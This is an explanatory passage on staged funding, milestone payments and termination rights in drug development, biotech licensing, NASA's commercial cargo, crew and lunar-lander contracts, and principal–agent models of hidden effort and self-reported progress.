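| Phase I | 10 | 47.3% | 100% | 10.00 |
| Phase II | 30 | 28.0% | 47.3% | 14.19 |
| Phase III | 150 | 55.0% | 13.2% | 19.87 |
| Application for approval | 5 | 91.8% | 7.3% | 0.36 |
| Total | 195 | 6.7% | | 44.42 |

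A company that had to pay for every step regardless of the results would spend 195. A company that stops when a drug fails spends about 44 on average, or about 49 with the older rates.

Average spending per drug falls from 49 to 44 because more drugs fail, but spending per approved drug rises from about 617 to 664. A lower average cost per project can mean that the gates are working well or that the projects are worse.

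With the newer rates, and ignoring the time value of money, an approved drug must be worth at least 664 to justify starting Phase I. This minimum drops to about 515 after a successful Phase I and to about 303 after a successful Phase II. Suppose a rival launches a better treatment during Phase II, and the drug's value on approval falls from 700 to 400. If Phase II succeeds, the company should still pay for Phase III, even though it would not have started Phase I for a drug worth 400.

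Companies seem to be stopping more drugs early. Chancellor reports that the Phase I success rate dropped from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23, and explains that companies increasingly use Phase I to look for early signs that a drug works. But when the Phase I rate fell from 52% to 47.3%, the Phase II rate also fell, from about 29% to 28%. It would have risen to 32% if the additional drugs dropped in Phase I had all been ones that would have failed in Phase II. Chancellor suggests that the easier discoveries may already have been made, and that companies now test more cancer drugs, which have only a 4.7% chance of approval. Changes like these could hide an improvement in Phase I screening, so the averages are not enough to tell whether it has improved.

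Clinical phases do little to limit how long development takes. Roland (2026), summarising the IQVIA Institute's report *Global R&D Trends 2026*, writes that success rates across the industry held steady in 2025, but development took as long as at any point in the past decade. Both the trials and the gaps between them had become longer.

### Licensing a drug from a small company

Many drugs begin at small companies that cannot afford the later trials. A small company can license its drug to a large one, which gets the right to develop and sell it. The large company pays an upfront fee, then *milestone payments* when the drug enters a new phase, wins approval or reaches a sales target. It also pays royalties, a share of the sales. Termination rights set out when the large company may end the agreement and who then owns the drug and the research.

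Announcements of such deals often give a single total for the upfront fee and every possible milestone payment. In the following illustrative licence for a drug about to enter Phase I, we assume that half of approved drugs reach their sales targets.

| Payment due | Amount | Chance that it falls due | Expected payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At signing | 40 | 100% | 40.0 |
| When Phase II begins | 20 | 47.3% | 9.5 |
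| When Phase III begins | 60 | 13.2% | 7.9 |
| On approval | 180 | 6.7% | 12.0 |
| On reaching sales targets | 700 | 3.3% | 23.4 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 92.8 |

This deal would be reported as worth up to 1,000, but the large company has promised only 40 and will pay about 93 on average. It could also spend more than 1,000, because that figure excludes royalties and the cost of any trials the company has to run.

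These milestones often protect the small company less than a start-up's milestones protect its founder. A founder who finishes the prototype can require the investor to pay. By contrast, a large drug company that controls the trials owes the Phase III payment only if it chooses to start Phase III. Settling the price years earlier protects the small company from demands for a lower one at each gate, but its partner can still abandon the drug.

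If the small company runs the trials, a payment for starting a trial gives it a reason to start too soon. Bonatti and colleagues mention drug firms that rush compounds into trials, even though this raises the risk that the regulator will reject them.

### Paying for research inside another company

Large companies also sign agreements before there is any drug to test. Robinson and Stuart (2007), in *Financial Contracting in Biotech Strategic Alliances*, analysed 125 contracts for early research at small biotechnology companies and found staged investment throughout. An earlier draft, Robinson and Stuart (2002), covers 126 contracts for genomics research, in which the small company looked for genes and proteins that a future drug might act on. Only 35 included an upfront payment, but in 81 the large company took shares in the small one. The draft's measure of deal size also includes contingent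 payments that might never be made.

The funder's right to stop early varied widely between contracts. In 1994, Bristol Myers Squibb agreed to pay Cadus up to $4 million a year for three years of research. It also bought $12.5 million of shares at the start, and another $5 million after Cadus reached a research milestone. Either side could end the agreement only if the other seriously breached it, so Bristol Myers Squibb could not leave just because the research was disappointing. Biogen's five-year agreement with CuraGen, signed in 1997, also staged the money. But Biogen could leave at any time after the second year with six months' notice, including when the research no longer looked promising.

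Robinson and Stuart point out that a venture capitalist funds a whole company, whereas these agreements fund one project inside a company that has others. The researchers may spend the money on work that the funder does not own. To prevent this, 57 of the 126 contracts specified how many full-time staff would work on the project, and 16 named particular scientists. Many of the large companies also promised to pursue the partner's drugs as vigorously as their own. Industry insiders told Robinson and Stuart that nobody had an explicit way to check such promises.

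Laboratory findings are also much harder to verify than the start of a trial. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a promising microscope reading that only the scientist can interpret. The scientist may hide such a reading or fake one, depending on which pays better.

*Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements* (Lerner and Malmendier, 2010) argues that termination rights can discourage researchers from diverting funding to other work. If the parties already have a specific compound, they can list the experiments and check that the researchers do them. If they don't, the funder may see that the researchers have drifted onto other work but be unable to prove it in court. The paper proposes letting the funder stop for any reason and, if it does, take the rights to the researchers' side discoveries as well as to the planned drug.

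In a simple version of their model, the research costs the funder 50. If the researchers stay on the project, the drug is worth 100 to the funder and the side discoveries are worth 10 to the researchers. If they divert the money, the drug is worth only 40, but the side discoveries are worth 30. The funder could finish the drug without the researchers and keep 80% of its value, and could also get 30% of the value of the side discoveries.

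| | Researchers stay on the project | Researchers divert the money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Funder receives if it continues | 100 | 40 |
| Funder receives if it stops and takes all the rights | 80 + 3 = 83 | 32 + 9 = 41 |
| What the funder does | Continues | Stops |
| What the researchers receive | 10 | 0 |

If the funder could not stop the project, the researchers would divert the money, and the funder would refuse to pay 50, because it would expect to get back only 40. If the funder can stop the project, the researchers stay on it, but only if stopping also gives the funder the rights to their side discoveries. If the researchers kept those rights, they would get 30 by diverting the money whatever the funder did. The funder would not stop the project anyway, since it would get 32 by stopping and 40 by continuing.

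The funder might also abuse its right to stop. If it could keep 98% of the drug's value without the researchers, stopping would bring it 98 + 3 = 101 even when they had done everything it asked. If it must pay a termination fee of 2, stopping brings it only 99, so it continues when the researchers are honest but still stops if they divert the money.

To test the theory, Lerner and Malmendier collected 580 research agreements signed between 1980 and 2001. In 37% of them, the parties had not specified a leading drug candidate. As the model predicts, these agreements were more likely to combine a termination right with a transfer of broader rights to the funder. In the 2008 version of their paper, the relationship was stronger among the research companies with the least money. The model predicts this too, because a company with cash could compensate the funder in other ways.

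The results show that companies write the contracts the theory recommends, but not that these contracts keep researchers on the project, which would be stronger evidence. The transfer of rights is also not standard. In the genomics deals Robinson and Stuart studied, ownership most often went back to the research company after a termination, unless that company had broken the agreement.

### Companies with only one drug

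A small company with one drug has a strong reason to keep going, because stopping may mean closing. Guedj and Scharfstein expressed this as a rule for entering Phase II. The company's managers go ahead if

pX − I + b ≥ A.

Here p is the chance that Phase II succeeds, X is what the drug is then worth, I is the cost of the trial and A is what the company could get by selling the drug now. The remaining term, b, is what keeping the project alive is worth to the managers personally, which shareholders would want them to ignore. If success is worth 150, the trial costs 30 and the drug has no resale value, shareholders want to continue only if p is at least 20%. With b at 15, the managers continue as long as p is at least 10%.

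Senior managers at a large company also like to have projects to run, but they have many to choose from. Stopping one drug frees money for another, so they have less reason to favour a weak drug.

Guedj and Scharfstein tested whether companies behaved this way by following 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies had put into Phase I. They identified the trials from the 1990 to 2002 abstracts of a major cancer conference. They classed companies with annual revenue of up to $30 million as early-stage, and split these by whether they held less than $30 million in cash.

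| | Established companies | Early-stage, less cash | Early-stage, more cash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drugs in Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Entered Phase II within two years | 63 (45%) | 28 (51%) | 31 (76%) |
| Of those, entered Phase III within another three years | 22 (35%) | 7 (25%) | 1 (3%) |
| Share of all the Phase I drugs that got this far | 16% | 13% | 2% |

Early-stage companies moved 61% of their drugs into Phase II, compared with 45% at established companies. But on average, tumours shrank in 6% of patients in the early-stage companies' Phase II trials, compared with 12% in the established companies' trials. By the time of the study, the FDA had approved 6% of the early-stage companies' drugs and 15% of the established companies' drugs.

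Guedj and Scharfstein found little sign that early-stage companies were pursuing larger payoffs, which would have justified continuing with drugs that were unlikely to succeed. The two groups' drugs were about equally novel, and accounting for market size made no real difference. The early-stage companies' drugs that reached the market also sold less, although there were only seven of them.

But lenient screening cannot explain the whole difference. If small companies had started with equally good drugs and merely let more of them through, at least as large a share would have reached Phase III as at established companies. Only 8 of their 96 drugs (8%) did, compared with 16% at established companies. Small companies probably also started with weaker drugs or ran their trials less well. An earlier study by Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira attributed larger companies' better results in later phases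 to experience. A shortage of money for Phase III is a less likely explanation, since the early-stage companies with more cash did worst.

The comparison by cash is the best evidence that managers' own interests affected the decision. Companies with little cash had to persuade outsiders to pay for Phase II, and they advanced drugs at nearly the same rate as established companies. Companies that already had the money could decide for themselves, and they advanced three-quarters of their drugs. However, the contrast in Phase III rests on only eight drugs, and over-optimism would produce the same pattern as self-interest. Guedj and Scharfstein acknowledge that b could represent either.

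Having a large partner did not seem to help. Of the early-stage companies' drugs, 62.5% were part of an alliance, but these moved into Phase II about as often as the rest. In related work, Guedj found that large companies were more willing to advance a drug they were developing with a small partner than one of their own. Some principals also have reasons to want a drug to advance. Guedj and Scharfstein suggest that a venture capitalist might push for a later-phase trial because it makes a company easier to take public.

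Escalation of commitment probably adds to the problem. In *Excess Commitment in R&D*, Guenzel and Liu (2023) found that drug companies were more likely to advance a trial after unexpected delays or cost increases, including increases caused by exchange rates, which have no bearing on whether a drug works.

A high pass rate is therefore hard to interpret without the results of the next stage. Roland reports that small companies using AI to find or design drugs recently got 75% of them through Phase I, a much higher share than similar companies that did not use AI. If they had been less strict about which drugs passed, more should have failed in Phase II, but their Phase II pass rate matched that of their peers, though the sample was small. With the illustrative costs used earlier, raising the Phase I rate from 47.3% to 75% would increase the chance of approval from 6.7% to 10.6% but reduce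 spending per approved drug only from 664 to 609, because most of the extra drugs would fail later in more expensive trials.

A funder should be wary of giving a small company the next stage's money in advance if the company's survival depends on passing the gate. Holding the money back means the company must convince someone else that the project is worth funding, but it also exposes good projects to the funding gaps that close viable start-ups. The funder could adapt the exit payment that Laux proposed for founders by promising to pay for work on a second drug candidate if the company recommends stopping the first.

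## NASA's milestone contracts for spacecraft

A small company that must persuade outside investors before each stage faces a check that its managers do not control. NASA, the US space agency, built this check into its agreements in 2006, when it began paying private companies to develop spacecraft. To meet some of the milestones, the companies had to raise private money. NASA has since used fixed milestone payments in three programmes, for cargo ships to the International Space Station, capsules for its crews, and landers for the Moon. Across these programmes, NASA's power to stop a project changed with the alternatives it had.

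### Buying cargo ships by the milestone

NASA planned to retire the space shuttle in 2010, which would leave the International Space Station about 40 tonnes short of supplies over the next five years. It budgeted $500 million for its Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS) programme to help companies develop cargo spacecraft. The companies had to raise the rest of the money themselves and would own what they built. In August 2006, NASA signed agreements with SpaceX, for up to $278 million, and with Rocketplane Kistler of Oklahoma City, for up to $206.8 million.

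Each company proposed its own milestones, and NASA negotiated the dates, payments and success criteria. Under NASA's *Space Act Agreement* with Rocketplane Kistler, the company gave 30 days' notice of each milestone so that NASA could watch the test or receive the documents. NASA then had 30 days to decide whether the result met the criteria. If the work cost more than expected, NASA paid nothing extra. In return, NASA accepted limited control. It could not audit the company's financial records, and its approval covered only the parts of the design that affected the station or the safety of NASA crews.

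Under this milestone financing, NASA's option to abandon the project was also narrow, and losing confidence in the project was not sufficient grounds. If the company missed a milestone, NASA could end the agreement after consulting the company and giving 30 days' written notice, and would owe nothing more. Otherwise, unless the company consented, NASA could leave only for reasons such as war, a national emergency or the actions of other parts of the government.

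The payment schedules show how much money depended on passing the last gates. Rocketplane Kistler's schedule comes from its agreement with NASA. The schedules for SpaceX and for Orbital Sciences, which joined in 2008, come from GAO's *NASA* (2009), a report by Congress's audit office.

| $ million | Rocketplane Kistler | SpaceX | Orbital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole agreement | 206.8 | 278 | 170 |
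| Due before the first flight | 146.2 (71%) | 248 (89%) | 167.5 (99%) |
| Due for the flights themselves | 60.6 (29%) | 15 (5%) | 2.5 (1%) |

SpaceX's remaining $15 million was for reviews and a test between its flights. If its first demonstration had failed and NASA had stopped there, NASA would have saved only $30 million of the $278 million. With Orbital, NASA would have saved $2.5 million.

Early payments make sense for companies that must buy engines and build test stands years before a launch. But paying early meant that the companies' incentive to fly had to come mostly from having their own money at stake and from hoping to win much larger contracts to deliver the cargo.

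### Stopping Rocketplane Kistler

Rocketplane Kistler wanted to finish the K-1, a reusable rocket that had been in development for more than a decade. One of the company's parents had already gone through bankruptcy developing it. The company's business plan described the hardware as 75% complete by weight. NASA paid the company $7.3 million for completing a review of its plan, another $7.3 million for raising a first round of private financing and $17.5 million for completing a review of the system's requirements.

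The fourth milestone was a second financing round, originally due in February 2007. Berger (2007) reported in *Time Runs out for RpK; New COTS Competition Starts Immediately* that the company needed $500 million of private capital and struggled from the beginning to raise it. It missed a renegotiated deadline in May, then failed to complete a design review of its cargo module on schedule. NASA sent formal notice on 7 September and ended the agreement on 18 October.

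By then NASA had paid $32.1 million, or 16% of the total. It opened a new competition for the remaining $174.7 million within days, according to SpaceNews. In February 2008 it awarded Orbital a $170 million agreement.

A financing milestone is hard to pass by window dressing. Rocketplane Kistler had to produce a bank statement showing that the first payment had arrived, and investors risking their own money had good reason to examine the project closely. But investors also turn down sound projects, including many viable start-ups. The missed design review makes premature termination look less likely here, although a company running out of money will also have trouble finishing its designs.

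NASA protected its money better than its time. Eight months passed between the original financing deadline and the termination, and NASA needed another four to choose Orbital as a replacement. The contract allowed NASA to use the company's data and to buy equipment that public money had helped pay for, at a discount equal to the public share of the cost. In Neher's theory of staged financing, such assets protect an investor if the agent leaves. Here they were probably worth little, because NASA had paid for a plan, a fundraising round and a requirements review, which would have given Orbital little to build on.

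Stopping was also easy because SpaceX was meeting its milestones, several other companies had already signed unfunded agreements with NASA, and no cargo yet depended on the K-1.

### Cargo ships that arrived late

SpaceX completed its first 14 milestones on time, although it and NASA had rescheduled some of them in February 2008. In March 2009 it missed the fifteenth, a readiness review for its first demonstration flight. NASA consulted the company about the cause and carried on. That seems to have been the right decision, since SpaceX's Dragon has carried cargo since 2012, but the 2009 schedule had called for the first paid delivery in 2010.

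Orbital also succeeded. Its Cygnus ship, now owned by Northrop Grumman, has been in service for more than a decade, according to *Unlocking the Future Space Economy*, an overview by NASA's Office of Inspector General. Under the agreements as of June 2009, NASA had promised the two successful companies $448 million for development. The money lost on Rocketplane Kistler brought the total to about $480 million, excluding any later commitments and the price of the deliveries.

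Those deliveries were the second stage and the larger commitment. NASA had intended to buy them only after the companies had demonstrated their ships. But in December 2008, before either had flown a demonstration, it awarded SpaceX 12 missions for about $1.6 billion and Orbital eight for about $1.9 billion.

NASA needed commercial cargo ships soon to supply the space station. According to GAO, they were to carry 36.9 of the 82.7 tonnes of dry cargo the station needed between 2010 and 2015. If they were still not ready in 2011, NASA would have to keep fewer than six astronauts on board. It had no plans to buy more Russian cargo ships after 2011, and ordering one took at least two years. Dropping SpaceX or Orbital in 2009 would therefore have harmed NASA far more than dropping Rocketplane Kistler did in 2007, even though the remaining development payments were small.

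NASA's American cargo deliveries now depend on one rocket. In 2016, NASA signed a second set of cargo contracts, worth up to $14 billion, with SpaceX, Orbital's successor and the Sierra Nevada Corporation. Sierra's spaceplane has not yet flown, and Dragon and Cygnus both now launch on SpaceX's Falcon 9, so a fault in that rocket could ground both of NASA's American cargo suppliers at once.

### Two crew capsules at fixed prices

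After the shuttle's last flight in 2011, American astronauts could reach the station only on Russian spacecraft, at up to $90 million a seat. In 2014, NASA signed fixed-price contracts with SpaceX and Boeing to develop capsules and fly crews. It wanted two different systems so that a fault in one would not leave it without transport.

| | SpaceX's Crew Dragon | Boeing's Starliner |
| --- | --- | --- |
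| Contract in 2014 | $2.6 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Date agreed for a working vehicle | 2017 | 2017 |
| NASA certification to carry crews | 2020 | Not yet |
| Crewed missions by June 2026 | 12 | One test flight |

The fixed price protected taxpayers from most of Boeing's overruns. SpacePolicyOnline's *Still No Date for Starliner’s Next Flight* reports that Boeing had absorbed about $2 billion of them by February 2025. Under a cost-plus contract, NASA would have paid most of that.

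Even so, NASA paid Boeing more than the fixed price, hoping to speed up the work and reduce delays. In 2019 the inspector general questioned some of the payments as unnecessary. The office has given conflicting figures for the amount. Its overview of the crew and cargo programmes gives $187 million, while a June 2026 release, NASA OIG's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, gives $43 million. A buyer that badly wants a particular supplier to succeed can face something close to hold-up, even if the supplier never threatens to leave.

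### The 2024 test flight

Starliner had a troubled uncrewed flight in 2019 and a more successful one in 2022. In June 2024, it carried the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the station. Five thrusters failed as it approached, and for a time the capsule could not fully control its movement. Helium leaked from seven of the eight manifolds in its service module. The astronauts docked safely, but NASA decided not to bring them home in Starliner and landed it empty. The mission should have lasted about ten days, but they stayed on the station for more than nine months, until a SpaceX capsule brought them back.

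NASA appears to have approved Starliner's crewed test flight before the spacecraft was ready. The agency's investigation found that its "limited-touch" management had left it knowing too little about the system to certify it confidently (SpacePolicyOnline, *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*, 2026). Boeing had also let the propulsion system operate outside its qualified limits (NASASpaceflight, 2026).

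According to the inspector general, NASA never used its limited right to see Boeing's data from flight-simulator training, so it did not fully analyse failures in the simulations. The inspector general also concluded that NASA had been overconfident because Boeing had long experience and was using parts that had flown before.

The investigators also found pressure to approve the flight. NASA wanted to keep two crew systems, which influenced discussions of risk and sometimes put the programme's survival ahead of safety. In remarks quoted by The Space Review, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said witnesses commonly believed that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. Company managers who will not cancel a favoured product are in a similar position, but here a mistaken decision to launch put two lives at risk.

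NASA ordered the investigation before Isaacman took office, and the investigators finished their report in November 2025, a month before he was sworn in. The timing matters because he had flown twice on SpaceX's Crew Dragon before he joined NASA, so his criticism of SpaceX's rival might not seem neutral.

Concern for Starliner's reputation also delayed NASA's decision to put the flight in its most serious class of mishap, which it did only in February 2026. At first, the crew programme investigated itself. Isaacman put the costs at roughly $200 million, about 100 times the $2 million threshold for that class.

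### Still paying for Starliner

NASA had several choices short of cancelling the contract. In November 2025, NASA and Boeing cut the firm order from six flights to four, made the other two optional and agreed that the next flight would carry only cargo. The cut reduced the contract's value by $768 million to $3.732 billion, according to Particle.news' *NASA Cuts Starliner Missions, Sets Uncrewed Test Flight for 2026*. NASA reduced its commitment by cutting unflown missions, without giving up on a second capsule.

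In June 2026, however, the inspector general found that NASA had authorised further Boeing flights too early, when it was still uncertain whether they would take place. The auditors questioned another $127.9 million in payments. They advised NASA to defer payments for Starliner-3, as far as the contract allowed, until the capsule was certified. Howell (2026) reported in *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* that NASA accepted this and the other five recommendations.

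Following the advice would again put certification before payment for later missions. Boeing may meet a real milestone for the third mission, such as finishing a piece of hardware, but that hardware is worth little if the capsule never becomes safe enough to use it. Paying only after certification would put more of that risk on Boeing, which already had $558 million of costs on its books for future missions that NASA had not yet authorised.

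By September, the plan had changed again. Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026) reported that NASA intended to take up the options for the fifth and sixth flights. NASA need not pay for them early, because it can authorise and fund the work as the flights get closer (Emily B, *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*, 2026).

As of late October, the uncrewed Starliner-1 was due to launch in January 2027. It will test changes that reduce overheating around the thrusters. Boeing is also redesigning a thruster valve, but the new valve will not be ready until the crewed Starliner-2, planned for mid-2028. If that date holds, Starliner's first regular crew will fly 11 years later than originally agreed and only about two years before NASA plans to retire the station.

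### Cheap growth on the lunar landers

NASA chose the same kind of contract for the landers in Artemis, its programme to return astronauts to the Moon, signing with SpaceX in 2021 and Blue Origin in 2023. In March 2026, the inspector general reported that SpaceX's contract had grown by 6% and Blue Origin's by less than 1%. SpaceX's increase was $253 million, according to ISS Tracker's *Report criticizes delays in Artemis lunar lander development*. The auditors credited NASA's approach with controlling contract costs.

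These results are good for the budget, but they are a poor guide to how the work is going. If the figures for the November cut are right, Boeing's crew contract was worth $4.5 billion before it, only about 7% more than in 2014. By the same measure, NASA had controlled the cost of Starliner almost as well as that of SpaceX's lander. Starliner's problems appeared in Boeing's accounts, the launch schedule and the capsule itself.

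Both lander companies have fallen behind. According to the audit summary in NASA Watch's *OIG Report* (2026), SpaceX's lander will not be ready for a landing in June 2027, and NASA has been trying to speed up the work for a landing in 2028. The summary also attributes the low cost growth partly to contract changes that benefited both sides at no cost to the government. Such changes may be sensible, but NASA could still have made concessions, such as giving a company more time or easing a requirement. A full account of cost control would have to include them.

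Safety disputes also remain open. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* reports that NASA is not requiring the uncrewed demonstrations to follow the "test like you fly" principle, which means testing a vehicle as it will operate on the real mission. A demonstration can therefore satisfy a milestone while leaving part of the real mission untested. NASA and SpaceX also disagree about manual controls for the crew, according to Ars Technica's *NASA and SpaceX disagree about manual controls for lunar lander* (2026).

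A false pass would have worse consequences for a lander's crew than for a crew at the station, where Wilmore and Williams could wait for another spacecraft. If a lander fails catastrophically, NASA will have no way to rescue the crew, the auditors write in a passage quoted by Leonard David. The company may bear the financial loss under a fixed price, but NASA remains responsible for the astronauts.

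NASA could write more safety tests into the milestones, but each test it adds after signing gives the company a reason to ask for more money or time. Even with a fixed price, NASA also needs enough engineers of its own to judge the results. The inspector general warned in June that staff shortages could further weaken NASA's oversight of the crew capsules.

### What a second supplier adds

A right to stop is credible only if stopping is better for the buyer than going on. Suppose a working service is worth 100 to the buyer, who must pay another 30 to find out whether a struggling supplier can provide it. If the buyer has no alternative, it should continue when the chance of success is above 30%. The buyer may then have to accept delays and poor results that it would not have agreed to at the start.

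Now suppose a second supplier is already at work. Let *p* be the struggling supplier's chance of success, *q* the other's, V the value of the service and *c* the cost still to pay. If the buyer needs only one of them, and their chances are independent, the struggling supplier is worth keeping only if

*p*(1 − *q*)V > *c*, or *p* > *c* ÷ ((1 − *q*)V).

With *q* at 50%, the minimum chance of success rises from 30% to 60%. Once *q* reaches 70%, even a supplier certain to succeed is not worth another 30. A higher *q* therefore lets the buyer apply a much stricter gate without changing the contract with the struggling supplier.

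A buyer needs a viable alternative to be free to stop funding a supplier. NASA could credibly remove Rocketplane Kistler because SpaceX was making progress and other companies could compete for the unspent money. A buyer would have much less freedom to stop if the rival had only plans or needed five years to catch up, or if both suppliers relied on the same rocket, since one fault could then stop both.

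For crew transport, the second supplier has already proved its value. NASA's $2.6 billion contract with SpaceX allowed it to refuse the risk of bringing Wilmore and Williams home on Boeing's Starliner. NASA's overconfidence in Boeing suggests that if it had chosen only one company in 2014, it might well have chosen Boeing. It would then have had no other American capsule to bring them home, and would have faced strong pressure to use Starliner again.

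By the simple formula, NASA should probably have dropped Starliner once Crew Dragon was flying reliably. But the formula ignores NASA's bargaining position with SpaceX. If NASA stops paying Boeing, it can no longer credibly threaten to stop paying SpaceX. In May 2026, NASA filed to buy up to six more crew missions from SpaceX without competition, citing Boeing's delays among its reasons. Auditors have so far identified only a small extra cost from depending on SpaceX, $17 million to bring its flights forward, but a company with no rival has less reason to keep its prices low.

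Suppose the reliable supplier has a 95% chance of providing the service, and a working rival would save the buyer 40 in later negotiations. If the weaker supplier succeeds with probability *p*, keeping it is worth 5*p* + 40*p* − 30, so the buyer should continue if *p* is above two-thirds. Nearly all of the benefit comes from bargaining power. NASA could therefore reasonably keep paying for Starliner's repairs even though it already has a working capsule.

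The wish for a second supplier can be a reason for NASA to fund a spacecraft, but it is not a reason to put astronauts on board. Before the 2024 Starliner flight, NASA seems to have let that wish affect both decisions. It would be safer for programme managers to weigh the value of competition when they decide on funding, and for people whose careers do not depend on the launch to decide whether the vehicle is safe. Those people would also need enough access to the company's data to judge for themselves.

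NASA may soon lose its alternative to Boeing. SpaceX reportedly plans to retire Dragon by 2030, and Emily B expects NASA to rely on Boeing's Starliner alone for the station's last crews. NASA would then find it hardest to drop Boeing just as Starliner entered regular service.

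## Contract theory for long projects with hidden effort or hidden progress

NASA negotiated its contracts under pressure from the station's needs and with few suppliers to choose from. Economists can ask the simpler question of which contract would serve a principal best if it could write any contract it liked. The answer depends mainly on what the principal can see. The problem is harder when only the agent knows whether it has made any progress than when everyone can see the project's progress and only the agent's effort is hidden.

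### Visible progress, hidden effort

Bonatti and colleagues treat the easier case. Progress X starts at zero and changes over each short interval dt by

dX = a dt + σ dZ,

where a is the agent's effort, dZ is a random shock that averages zero, and σ measures how large the shocks are. The project is complete when X reaches a target, and the principal then receives its benefit. Until then, the principal can stop at any time and keep a smaller salvage value. The distance to the target is the work that both sides expect to remain. That distance can grow even while the agent works hard.

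Effort costs the agent φa²/2, so doubling the effort quadruples the cost. If the principal could see effort, it would pay the agent for that effort. It would ask for more effort as the target got closer, because the benefit would be nearer, and it would stop the project once progress fell to a fixed cutoff.

When effort is hidden, the principal can only reward progress, which depends partly on luck. The agent dislikes risk and wants compensation for bearing it. Bonatti and colleagues show that the best contract is the one the principal would choose with visible effort if φ rose to

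φ(1 + φηrσ²),

where η measures the agent's dislike of risk and r is the interest rate. Because effort now costs more, the principal buys less of it and stops sooner. If it can also choose the target, such as how good a product must be before launch, it chooses a less ambitious one.

The following example applies their equations to a project worth 100 when finished and 10 when abandoned. At the start, 20 units of work remain. The interest rate is 10%, φ and η are both 1, and σ² is 10, so hiding the effort doubles its effective cost.

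| | Effort visible | Effort hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value to the principal at the start | 33 | 20 |
| Effort at the start, in units a year | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Effort just before completion | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Remaining work at which the principal stops | 37 | 30 |
| Chance of completion | over 99% | 84% |

A principal who cannot see what the agent is doing is right to stop the project when 30 units of work are left, even though it would be worth continuing if the agent's actions were visible. Some premature termination is therefore part of the best available contract, and better judgement at the gate would not remove it.

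The model also qualifies the option view of research funding. In Roberts and Weitzman's model, which had no agent, more uncertainty always gave the principal a reason to keep going. In this model, uncertainty also makes progress a noisier measure of effort, which makes incentives more expensive, and either effect can outweigh the other.

### Why short contracts can be enough

In this setting, a chain of very short contracts works as well as one long one. At each moment, the principal compensates the agent for the cost of effort and for the risk, then adds or subtracts an amount for any surprise in progress. At the start of the example, the agent receives about 1 a year, plus or minus 1 for every unit by which progress beats or misses expectations.

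The agent collects what it has earned as it goes, so neither side has a sunk investment that the other could exploit. The agent loses nothing by leaving, and the principal gains nothing by changing the terms. In Fluck and colleagues' model, by contrast, the founder works early for a share that the investor can later reduce.

The result requires both that progress is public and that the agent can save and borrow freely. In a year when progress fell one standard deviation short, about 3.2 units, the agent in the example would owe the principal roughly 2. A contractor with a healthy balance sheet could pay that, but a founder with no money could not, which limits how far the result supports financing start-ups in rounds.

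### Restarts and hidden risks

Sometimes the principal can scrap a failing approach and pay a fixed cost to start a new one. Bonatti and colleagues mention software teams that discard an early version and AI developers that retrain a model from scratch. The principal should abandon an approach sooner than it would abandon the whole project, because it can still try another approach.

Effort is more expensive to buy when it is hidden, which can distort this choice in either direction. If a new approach would start close to the target, the principal restarts too readily, because paying the fixed cost avoids much of that effort. If it would start far from the target, most of the effort would remain, and the principal may keep the old approach too long.

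The agent may also take risks that the principal cannot see. In a model by Bonatti and colleagues, the agent can choose a faster method that makes a fatal breakdown more likely. Paying for progress makes that choice attractive. Suppose the agent earns 2 for each unit of progress, and the risky method adds half a unit a year but raises the annual breakdown rate by 0.1. The agent then earns an extra 1 a year by taking the risk. Leaving aside the agent's dislike of risk, the penalty for a breakdown must be at least 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 to deter it.

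Penalties are costly for the principal because a cautious agent wants compensation for facing them. Under certain conditions, the best contract therefore allows risk while the target is far away and a breakdown would destroy little, then introduces penalties once a breakdown would destroy enough progress. A larger reward for progress requires a larger penalty, so the principal cuts the reward when penalties begin, and the agent's effort drops abruptly.

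In this model, a breakdown only ends the project. Allowing hidden risks early on therefore makes sense for a prototype whose failure would harm nothing else, but not for a project that could hurt bystanders from the start, because the salvage value would not include their losses.

### When only the agent knows whether it has made progress

The person paying for a project cannot see many of its early results. In *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, Green and Taylor (2016) cite a survey in which 86% of software practitioners said they had encountered false reporting, most often in estimates and status reports. Green and Taylor ask whether a principal can still use reports it cannot check.

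Their project needs two breakthroughs. Each arrives randomly at rate λ while the agent works, and never arrives while the agent diverts the funding for private benefit. Everyone can see the second breakthrough, which completes the project, but only the agent sees the first. Unlike in Bergemann and Hege's models, everyone knows that the project is good, so a principal running it alone would never abandon it.

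A single deadline works badly here. As it approaches, an agent without a first breakthrough has almost no chance of making two in time, so it gives up and diverts the remaining money. The principal would like to stop funding those agents early. But if it announced that anyone without progress would lose funding in month 14, every agent would report progress by then, whether or not it had made any.

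In Green and Taylor's model, the best contract has a *soft deadline*. The principal asks for no report before this deadline, then asks whether the agent has made the first breakthrough. If the agent says yes, it gets a short, fixed period to finish. If it says no, it goes on probation, during which the principal ends the project at random, at a constant rate. An agent that reports a breakthrough before the project is ended gets the same fixed period to finish.

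Suppose a funder pays a laboratory $2 million a year for a project worth $7.4 million when complete. The researcher could divert half the money, and each breakthrough takes eight months of honest work on average. Under Green and Taylor's formulas, the soft deadline is at about 14 months, and a researcher who reports a breakthrough has 12 more months to finish. Probation would also last 12 months on average if no breakthrough came. The table shows what a researcher with no breakthrough can expect at month 14.

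| What the funder does after a "no" | Researcher gets by admitting it | Researcher gets by lying | Funder's expected gain after an honest "no" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ends the project | 0 | $1.0 million | None, because the researcher lies |
| Ends it and pays $1.0 million in severance | $1.0 million | $1.0 million | −$1.0 million |
| Starts probation | $1.0 million | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |

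The lie is worth $1.0 million to the researcher because it gives them 12 months of funding to divert. Honesty has to be worth as much. Severance pay would achieve that, much like the exit payment Laux proposed for founders, but probation is better for the funder because the researcher keeps working in the hope of a bonus and still has a 47% chance of finishing the project.

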